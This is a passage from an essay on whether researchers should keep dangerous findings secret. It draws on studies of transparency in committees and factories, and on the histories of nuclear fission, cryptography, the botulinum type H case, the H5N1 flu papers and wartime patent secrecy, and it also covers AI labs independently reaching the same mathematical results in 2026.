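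The main reason, in their model, is that members hide their biases towards high or low interest rates. A member who wants outsiders to think him an expert moves towards the position an unbiased expert would take. Some of the lost disagreement was therefore not worth having. A researcher who thinks every new technique will end in disaster might likewise become more careful if she had to publish her reasons.

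But nobody observes which interest rate was correct. Iaryczower and colleagues infer it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, using a model in which the economy is in one of two states. Their estimate of how often members were right depends on that model being accurate, and it leaves out any change in how hard members prepared.

They also found that people may cater to a particular audience. Twelve of the committee's members run regional banks. Once these members knew the transcripts would become public, they gave more weight to unemployment in their own regions, even though they were setting a rate for the whole country. In simulations, larger regional differences made their recommendations less accurate under transparency but had no effect under secrecy. AI researchers who publish their discussions might similarly start writing for their funders, their employer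 or their friends on an online forum.

### Who watches, and what they want

The audience also mattered in a factory. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied assembly lines at a huge mobile phone plant in China, where managers could see everyone. Students working undercover on the lines found that workers had discovered faster methods but hid them whenever a manager came near, because explaining why they had departed from the rules wasn't worth the trouble. Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few lines, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%.

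The workers behind the curtain could still see one another, so they had privacy as a group, which is close to what MIRI wanted from its retreats. But a manager could hold the workers accountable for results by counting the finished phones, whereas nobody can count the good ideas that a secret research group produces.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. This expectation could make them think more carefully, but only under fairly narrow conditions. They had to know they would need to justify themselves before they formed an opinion, and they had to be unaware of the audience's views. The audience had to be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about the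 outcome. People who knew the audience's views tended to adopt them, and those who had already committed themselves mostly looked for ways to defend what they had said.

General publication meets few of these conditions. Readers vary in what they know, many have obvious opinions, and authors often learn what readers object to only after taking a position. A small panel of informed outsiders would meet more of them, if the group knew from the start that the panel would question its methods. Such a panel could preserve much of the discipline that comes from outside scrutiny without revealing the reasoning to attackers.

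### What carries over to researchers

None of the students, central bankers or factory workers were researching a dangerous technology. But like the researchers who discovered how to combine A and B, they worked in small groups where some members knew more than others, and they cared what observers thought of them. In a private meeting, the dissenting researcher would probably find it easier to raise his objection, and a colleague would probably find it easier to admit that she didn't understand technique B.

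The evidence is weaker for the claim MIRI cared most about, that privacy helps people have original ideas. The jar experiment had one right answer, and central bankers choose among a few interest rates. Bernstein's factory study comes closest to testing this claim, but the workers already had better methods, and the curtain mainly let them use those methods openly.

Outsiders also couldn't help in most of these studies. The observer in Zurich could grade the committee but couldn't warn its members that they were about to choose the wrong jar. Readers of a published argument can point out mistakes, which is one of the main benefits of openness, and most of these studies don't measure it.

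The studies also tested a stricter form of disclosure than the full transparency norm requires. The Federal Reserve published nearly every word with the speaker's name attached, whereas a research group could talk privately and then publish its reasons and doubts without saying who held them. None of these studies tested that arrangement. It seems likely to preserve much of the honesty that Fehrler and Hughes saw under secrecy, though in a group of five, colleagues in the same field may well guess who dissented.

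If researchers had to publish records of their meetings, they might also hold the real discussion somewhere else. Greenspan predicted that committee members would talk one-to-one beforehand and arrive with fixed positions. Hansen and colleagues think this does not explain their results, because members took the rules on open government seriously and the effects were stronger among regional presidents, who had fewer chances to meet the chairman informally. Staff at a private laboratory might move their discussions more easily, because they have no such rules and share a building.

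### What delay offers

A delay before publication might let people speak freely while still holding them to account later. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that five years is too short for this. Members knew that outsiders wouldn't read their words for five years, yet they changed how they spoke. Five years is a small part of a career, and a young economist could expect to be looking for another job when the transcript appeared. The European Central Bank set a 30-year delay for the minutes of its meetings before 2015. Most speakers will have retired by the time the minutes are released, so they have less reason to conform, but also less reason to prepare.

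Delaying publication can also give defenders time to find a remedy, but how long they need doesn't depend on anyone's career. A group could therefore set one date for publishing how its members argued and another for the technical details. Delayed publication still doesn't help an outsider who has to decide today whether to believe a warning.

### An experiment that would help

A better test would use actual researchers and harmless problems with known answers. Teams could examine technical arguments in which the experimenters had planted mistakes, and also propose solutions to open-ended problems. The experimenters would assign each team at random to one of four rules:

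- The team publishes only its joint conclusion.
- It talks privately, then publishes its reasons and doubts without names.
- It publishes a full transcript with names at once.
- It publishes the same transcript after five years.

Experimenters could count the planted mistakes each team found, have judges who didn't know the team's rule rate its ideas, and ask members confidentially about doubts they had not raised. Outside readers would then try to correct whatever each team had published. Comparing the answers before and after correction would show whether the readers made up for any loss of frankness caused by publicity.

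The experiment would need more than 800 independent decisions under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 27% to 33%, the difference found in Zurich. Fehrler and Hughes had about 300, many of them by the same people. Giving every team many small problems would help, though decisions by the same team are not fully independent. The experimenters also couldn't ethically include a real route to catastrophe, so they would miss any inhibition that comes from fear of the idea itself, which is part of what MIRI's researchers described.

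## How long secrets last: nuclear fission and cryptography

Withholding a dangerous finding protects people only until someone else discovers, steals or guesses it. This period is T in the formula for the risk of publishing, and the values used in the examples, six months and four years, were assumptions. Nuclear physicists around the Second World War and government cryptographers from the 1970s on kept important results secret, and later records show roughly how long some of those secrets lasted.

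### Szilard's appeal for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, after fleeing Nazi Germany. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the energy released would grow enormously. Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

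In December 1938, experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep his work on fission secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work.

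On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a bomb might be possible and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

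Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, but a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publication. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

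At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, who would later argue for an open world, agreed to take part, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

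Joliot's group refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group doubted that every laboratory would comply or that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An inaccurate American news release had also led them to think that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their result. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

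On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German physicists to write to theirs. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) says instead that one of the Germans, Georg Joos, wrote after hearing a colleague lecture on fission. Both could be true, since the lecturer may have discussed the French results. But Joliot was right that his group's silence would have achieved little unless everyone else stayed silent too.

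### Censorship without a government

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but most American scientists kept publishing. Szilard asked a US government committee on uranium to do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral suggested at one of its meetings that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret, and he did. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which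 the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

Other physicists didn't realise that their work was dangerous. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, because they had not connected it with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a small group. Breit expected to publish these later, with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

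Turner's idea stayed secret for about two months. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives. He had neptunium in mind, not plutonium, so he had found only part of Turner's idea. The Berkeley paper may have helped him.

### Whether silence misled Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite (a form of carbon) and heavy water (a rare form of water) both work. Fermi's secret measurement suggested that graphite would be good enough. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that it wouldn't be, and the German project concentrated on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

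Weart argues that if Fermi had published his number, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed", because the Germans would have known that Bothe was wrong. Reed also blames Bothe's experimental error for turning the Germans to heavy water. On this view, withholding the number, as Szilard urged Fermi to do, may have been one of the most valuable acts of secrecy in the history of science.

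Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this after translating the German reports. They give absorption in millibarns, and a higher number means more neutrons are lost. One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German graphite. Like Fermi, he relied on an inaccurate value for another property of carbon, and Park and colleagues estimate that the German graphite's true absorption was about 7.7. The figure for the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor was about 4.1.

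Even without Bothe's error, the German graphite was close to useless, mainly because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, and a German army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany was also short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel.

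The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. Fermi's secret value of 3.0 was roughly correct for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think he got it only because of flaws in his method. When he repeated the measurement in 1942, he got 4.9. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could order manufacturers to give graphite priority over everything else.

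Park and colleagues have the better argument, since the German army rejected graphite after its scientists had found the impurity. Still, publishing the low American figure in 1940 would have supported Werner Heisenberg's prediction, which was also 3.0, and might have led the Germans to look harder for pure graphite while they had time. After the war, a manager at Siemens, which made the graphite, claimed the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. But that would not have been enough for a reactor, so Fermi's silence probably had much less effect than Weart suggests.

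### How Moscow found out

The censorship itself gave the Soviet Union a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books calls the paper very significant and says it became publicly invisible once in print. In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

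The Soviet analysts who later studied the Space Shuttle also inferred that the Americans were hiding something, but they guessed wrong about what it was. Flerov guessed correctly because he knew which subject had stopped appearing in journals and what physicists could do with it. Breit's committee might have hidden more by letting through a steady supply of dull papers on fission.

Flerov's letter may not have mattered much, since Moscow had better sources. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an article on an espionage history website, says that John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, began passing secret documents to Moscow after it sent out a questionnaire on atomic research in the summer of 1941. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian describes Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs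 and David Greenglass. Reed says that the Soviet Union based its first reactor, completed in 1946, on an American design obtained through espionage.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test and eight years after Cairncross began passing documents. Much of that delay came from the difficulty of finding uranium and building factories in a country devastated by war. Secrecy had failed long before the Soviet test, so the four years between the two tests do not measure how long secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb, though people sometimes cite them that way. When a weapon needs an enormous industry, a country can lose the secret and still have years before its rival can use it. The group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B would have no such protection, because combining them takes few resources and anyone else who had the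 idea could use it almost immediately.

Outsiders could also work out secrets from what the government had published. The US government released an official report on the bomb in August 1945, but left out material for security reasons and barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began meeting that autumn to study the report and used their own knowledge to go beyond it. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a volume for publication, which included some information that was still secret.

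### An attack that stayed secret for sixteen years

Cryptographers have kept some secrets for much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Banks and many other businesses came to rely on it. While designing it, IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. An attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than chance would predict, the attacker can use them to learn about the secret key.

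IBM knew of the attack by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. The NSA, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, advised IBM on the cipher and apparently already knew of the attack. IBM and the NSA agreed not to publish the design rules, because anyone who read them could work out the attack and use it on other ciphers. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the attack independently and presented it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the story in 1994.

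The secret therefore lasted about 16 years after IBM's discovery, and longer for the NSA. Hardly anyone outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, so few people could have made the discovery. Withholding it also left other designers' ciphers exposed to attack. In 1987 Japanese researchers published a cipher called FEAL, which was very weak against differential cryptanalysis. The secrecy did not benefit people who trusted FEAL, though the NSA may have seen an advantage in it because the agency also broke codes.

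British government cryptographers made a more important discovery, public-key cryptography, which people now use whenever they connect to a secure website. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key first. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, showed in 1970 that they could, in principle, avoid this step. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

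Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ's secrets had lasted between two and six years. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, about 20 years after the methods became public.

### Two unexplained designs

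Cryptographers distrust secrecy about how a cipher works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this attitude to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park concede that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but argue that relying on this creates a false sense of security.

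DES followed Kerckhoffs's rule, since the government published the entire cipher and kept only the reasons for the design secret. The core of DES is eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes, that scramble the message. Nobody explained how IBM had chosen the numbers, and the NSA had been involved, so critics suspected the tables hid a weakness the agency could exploit. A US Senate committee investigated and in 1978 reported no evidence of tampering, but many cryptographers remained suspicious.

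Biham and Shamir showed that the critics had been wrong about the tables. If IBM had chosen the numbers at random, DES would have been much easier to break. The critics were right about the key length, though. The NSA had pressed for a shorter key, and Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that someone could build a machine to try every possible key. In 1998 a campaign group built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days.

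Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating random numbers, which computers need to create secret keys. The US agency NIST published it as a standard in 2006, with the NSA's involvement. The method depends on two constants, and again nobody explained where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict all later output.

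Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having such a number, and nobody could prove that anyone had one. In 2013, newspapers reported on secret NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden that strongly suggested the agency had put a back door in the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the standard and withdrew it the following year.

Outsiders in 1977 and in 2007 saw almost the same thing, a published government standard that the NSA had helped create and that contained unexplained numbers. The numbers made the first standard stronger but probably made the second useless against the NSA. Jessica Taylor described the same problem for secret AI forecasts.

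The NSA could have generated the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG by a public procedure that left it no freedom to choose them. This would have revealed nothing dangerous, so the NSA had no good safety reason to leave the constants unexplained. The designers of DES could not have justified their tables so easily without giving away the attack. When an organisation withholds its reasons, outsiders can therefore ask whether it could have safely reassured them in some other way. But they could not have cleared DES this way in 1977, because they did not know there was an attack to keep secret.

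The suspicion also spread to later work. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization declined to adopt two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several countries questioned the agency's motives, although nobody had found a serious flaw in either cipher. The NSA's earlier conduct made any good reasons it had for those designs much harder to believe.

### Whether AI shortens the interval

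Rediscovery takes longer when few people have the skill to make the discovery, as with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. AI may remove much of this protection. In October 2026 two companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of true-or-false values in it. Solving the puzzle means determining whether some combination of those values satisfies a long list of conditions.

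*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic published a day later. If Anthropic had kept the result secret, the secret would have lasted ten days.

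Once the result was public, others quickly made it easier to understand. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 28 October, Lance Fortnow already pointed to simpler proofs by two other researchers. A month later, Cook (2026) described an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These researchers had seen the original result, so their speed doesn't show how soon they would have found it themselves. But it does suggest that a group that publishes a dangerous idea in a hard-to-follow form should not expect it to stay that way.

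The two companies' work coincided again in November, when both proved that VP and VNP are different. The problem is an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs differ in some key steps. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound than OpenAI's.

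These cases don't show that every secret will now last only a few days. A company that hears of a rival's result has a reason to release its own at once, so announcements can come closer together than discoveries. Both companies were also working on famous problems, where success brings prestige. There is no public list of dangerous ideas for AI companies to compete over, and the group's combination of A and B might not occur to anyone for years. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while testing whether A and B work together may require a laboratory.

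The refutation of the hypothesis had no immediate practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any problem small enough to fit in a computer's memory. So the case shows how quickly two laboratories can reach the same idea, but not how quickly either could have put it to practical use.

Simultaneous discovery is also much older than AI. In 1939, two groups on different continents found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, but they were among the very few groups able to do the experiment. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026, a doctoral student and a pair of professional cryptographers separately proved the same result with the same AI model. A non-expert also used an AI model to find the flaw in HAWK. If a model that thousands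 of people can use can reach a finding, the finding may stay secret only until another user asks a similar question.

### Secrets that are missing from the record

The table gives approximate intervals between a discovery and the date when someone outside the original group found or obtained it.

| Secret | Discovered | Known outside | Interval | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | March 1939 | Days | Another group's publication |
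| Turner's route to plutonium | May 1940 | July 1940 | 2 months | Partial rediscovery |
| British research on the bomb | Spring 1940 | Second half of 1941 | Over 1 year | Espionage |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Rediscovery |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Rediscovery |
| Cocks's public-key method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Rediscovery |
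| Williamson's public-key method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | Rediscovery |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 10 days | Rediscovery |

Historians can only list secrets that came out, so the average of these numbers isn't a reliable estimate of how long a secret typically lasts. If a laboratory made a discovery in 1950 that nobody has since leaked or made independently, it isn't in the table.

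The resulting error can be large. Suppose governments began keeping 100 secrets twenty years ago, and each has a 5% chance of coming out in any year. The average secret will last 20 years. By now about 64 will have come out, after an average of about 9 years. A historian who studied only those 64 would conclude that secrets last less than half as long as they do.

A secret can also seem to have lasted longer than it did, because a rival that discovers it may keep quiet, as GCHQ and the NSA did. Soviet cryptographers, for example, might have known about differential cryptanalysis in 1980, in which case the secret failed ten years before the technique was published.

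The group therefore cannot predict from these cases how long its idea will stay secret, but they suggest finding out how many others are working on the same problem. Szilard's secrets were short-lived because several capable groups were working on the same question, and IBM's lasted because hardly anyone was. The group could count the people who understand both A and B and check whether any of them are publishing work that leads towards the combination. It could also run a freely available AI model on its own computers, describe the general problem without mentioning the solution, and see how often the answers include combining A and B. If they do so repeatedly, the group should assume it has very little time. If they never do, the result is less informative, because the next model may be better.

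## What secrecy costs: uncorrected errors and slower research

Even a secret that never leaks can do harm. Designers went on publishing ciphers vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis because IBM and the NSA had kept the attack secret. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the corrections readers never made or the inventions that never happened. In one recent case, though, outsiders eventually obtained the secret and could check whether it had been worth keeping.

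### The toxin that no antitoxin could stop

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxin in case terrorists use the toxin. For four decades scientists knew of seven types and had antitoxins for all of them. Then a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found what looked like an eighth type in a sample from a sick baby. The team called it type H and reported that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it.

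In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery. The journal normally requires authors to put genetic sequences in a public database, but it let the team leave out the toxin's sequence, which someone might have used to make the toxin. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that they knew of no earlier life sciences paper from which anyone had removed material for security reasons.

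NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), an investigation based on interviews and internal emails, revealed that Arnon refused to share the bacteria and the sequence even with people who would have had to build a defence. Warning the public while withholding the information attackers would need had looked like a good example of selective disclosure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asks for the bacteria |
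| May 2012 | Arnon meets officials from several federal agencies, who also ask for them |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacteria |
| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence, and the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | Researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full results |

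The officials wanted to know whether the stockpile would protect anyone. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, wrote to Arnon that if the talks stayed unproductive he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious vulnerability to attack. An army research institute also went without.

Two university researchers tried to get the new toxin's sequence after the papers appeared. Andreas Rummel, of Hannover Medical School, said that laboratories needed at least part of the sequence to recognise patients poisoned by the toxin. By his account, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, asked for the bacteria or the sequence and got neither.

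When other scientists finally examined the bacteria, they found that the alarm had been mistaken. Maslanka, Luquez and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxins completely eliminated its effects. Maslanka told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. The team did have some reason to worry, since existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid but do so much less efficiently than they neutralise the familiar types, according to a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

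The team withheld the sequence because it mistakenly believed that no antitoxin worked, and nobody else could test that belief without the withheld material. Johnson (2014) came closest to correcting the mistake in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. He pointed out that a combination of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the team's own tests, and he correctly inferred that the toxin was mainly a hybrid, but he could not prove it.

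The CDC had its answer within a year of receiving the bacteria. If Arnon had handed them over soon after the meeting in May 2012, the agency might have finished before the papers came out, and the journal might never have announced a toxin that no antitoxin could stop. Instead, the government did not know for more than two years whether its stockpile would work, and other scientists had to determine the sequence again. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had the toxin during that time, so nobody died because of the delay.

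Readers also believed that someone independent had checked the decision. An editorial in the journal said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) replied for the US health department that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department admitted that it had wrongly told journalists the decision came from federal agencies. Arnon had asked the editors to correct that story.

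In a statement quoted in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the department said that it did not usually discover agents with implications for national security, and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed that the sequence was too dangerous to release at once, but wanted the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. The virologist Ron Fouchier made the same point to the journalist Helen Branswell: "Why rush now?" But the editors thought they had a duty to tell other scientists promptly.

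Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, gave what seems the fairest verdict. As CIDRAP reported, he praised the team and the journal for keeping the sequence from the public, but thought the team should have shared it in confidence with other laboratories. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that the authors could agree in advance on a release date. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) adds that even in the worst case the toxin could be used for terrorism but would not cause a global catastrophe, which favoured at least limited disclosure. Nearly all the damage came from refusing to share the sequence with laboratories that the government already trusted with dangerous bacteria, and the team could have avoided that damage without telling terrorists anything.

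### The bird flu papers

Fouchier knew about such decisions from experience. In 2011 his team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it is often fatal when it does. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. The experiments suggested that the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic.

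The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which Keim had chaired, read both manuscripts that autumn. It unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012), a statement explaining the decision, described the potential harm as "of unusually high magnitude" and judged that it exceeded the benefits of full publication. The researchers disagreed, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. *Nature*'s editor did not take a side. He said the journal recognised the motive for the advice and was discussing it with the board, but stressed that the full details of flu research matter for public health.

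In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists called for a 60-day pause in mutant flu research to allow time for debate. Scientific American's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies* recounts that they later extended it. Fouchier also explained that people had overestimated how easily his virus spread and how deadly it was to ferrets that caught it through the air. Both teams revised their manuscripts after presenting unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February.

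The board met again at the end of March and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

The twelve thought that nobody could use Fouchier's revised paper to do harm in the near term. They expected the findings to help health officials monitor the virus and plan vaccines. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it seemed to be hiding information those countries needed to protect themselves.

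The six read the same manuscript and concluded that it would directly enable misuse. They doubted that natural viruses would evolve the way the laboratory's had, so health officials watching for the laboratory's mutations might miss more important ones. They also thought that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Butler reported at the time, in *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work*, that some outside scientists shared this doubt.

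One of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of arranging the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. His letter called the evidence the board heard "one-sided", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH denied the charge and said he had misunderstood the meeting's purpose, which was to judge the revised manuscripts, not the originals.

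The majority and the minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them. It had none, so in practice the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling hardly anyone. The government still had no such system when the type H papers came out the following year.

Both flu papers appeared in full in 2012, so nobody can say what harm redacting them would have done. The dispute delayed publication by some months and interrupted the research for longer. It also revealed which experiments the US government found most frightening. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire in this way, and they consider the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

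### What the absence of misuse proves

Nobody is known to have used the flu papers to cause harm, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was right. If publication added a 0.5% chance of misuse every year, the probability of seeing no misuse in the 14 years since 2012 would still be about 93%, compared with 100% if publication added no danger. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that publication added no danger at 52%. Misuse might also go unseen, since a government that used the papers in a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to announce it.

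The evidence for benefits is not much better. A health agency might react sooner to a worrying strain because of the papers, but nobody could easily show that the agency would otherwise have reacted too late.

Secrecy can also lead well-meaning scientists into danger. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some people thought the paper should never have been published. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts also think the paper encouraged the development of smallpox drugs.

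### Eleven thousand secret inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses US Patent Office records to study how much research secrecy prevents. The records provide many secrets to compare and a reason why some lasted longer than others. Under a law of July 1940, the office could order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might endanger public safety or defence. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. During the Second World War, the office issued such orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, for inventions including radar, code machines and synthetic rubber.

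Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same year and field of technology, then checked whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Gross needed the second step because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which later patents cited more often in spite of the secrecy. The length of secrecy varied because the office cancelled nearly all the orders on a single day, 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months.

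Among inventions by companies that were not doing research for the war effort, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited by a later patent. Patent examiners added most of these citations to identify closely related earlier work, so the citations are a reasonable guide to whether anyone later invented something similar.

Two checks make it more likely that secrecy was the cause. Gross found no such pattern among thousands of other inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He also found none in companies' citations of their own patents, as one would expect, since companies always knew about their own inventions.

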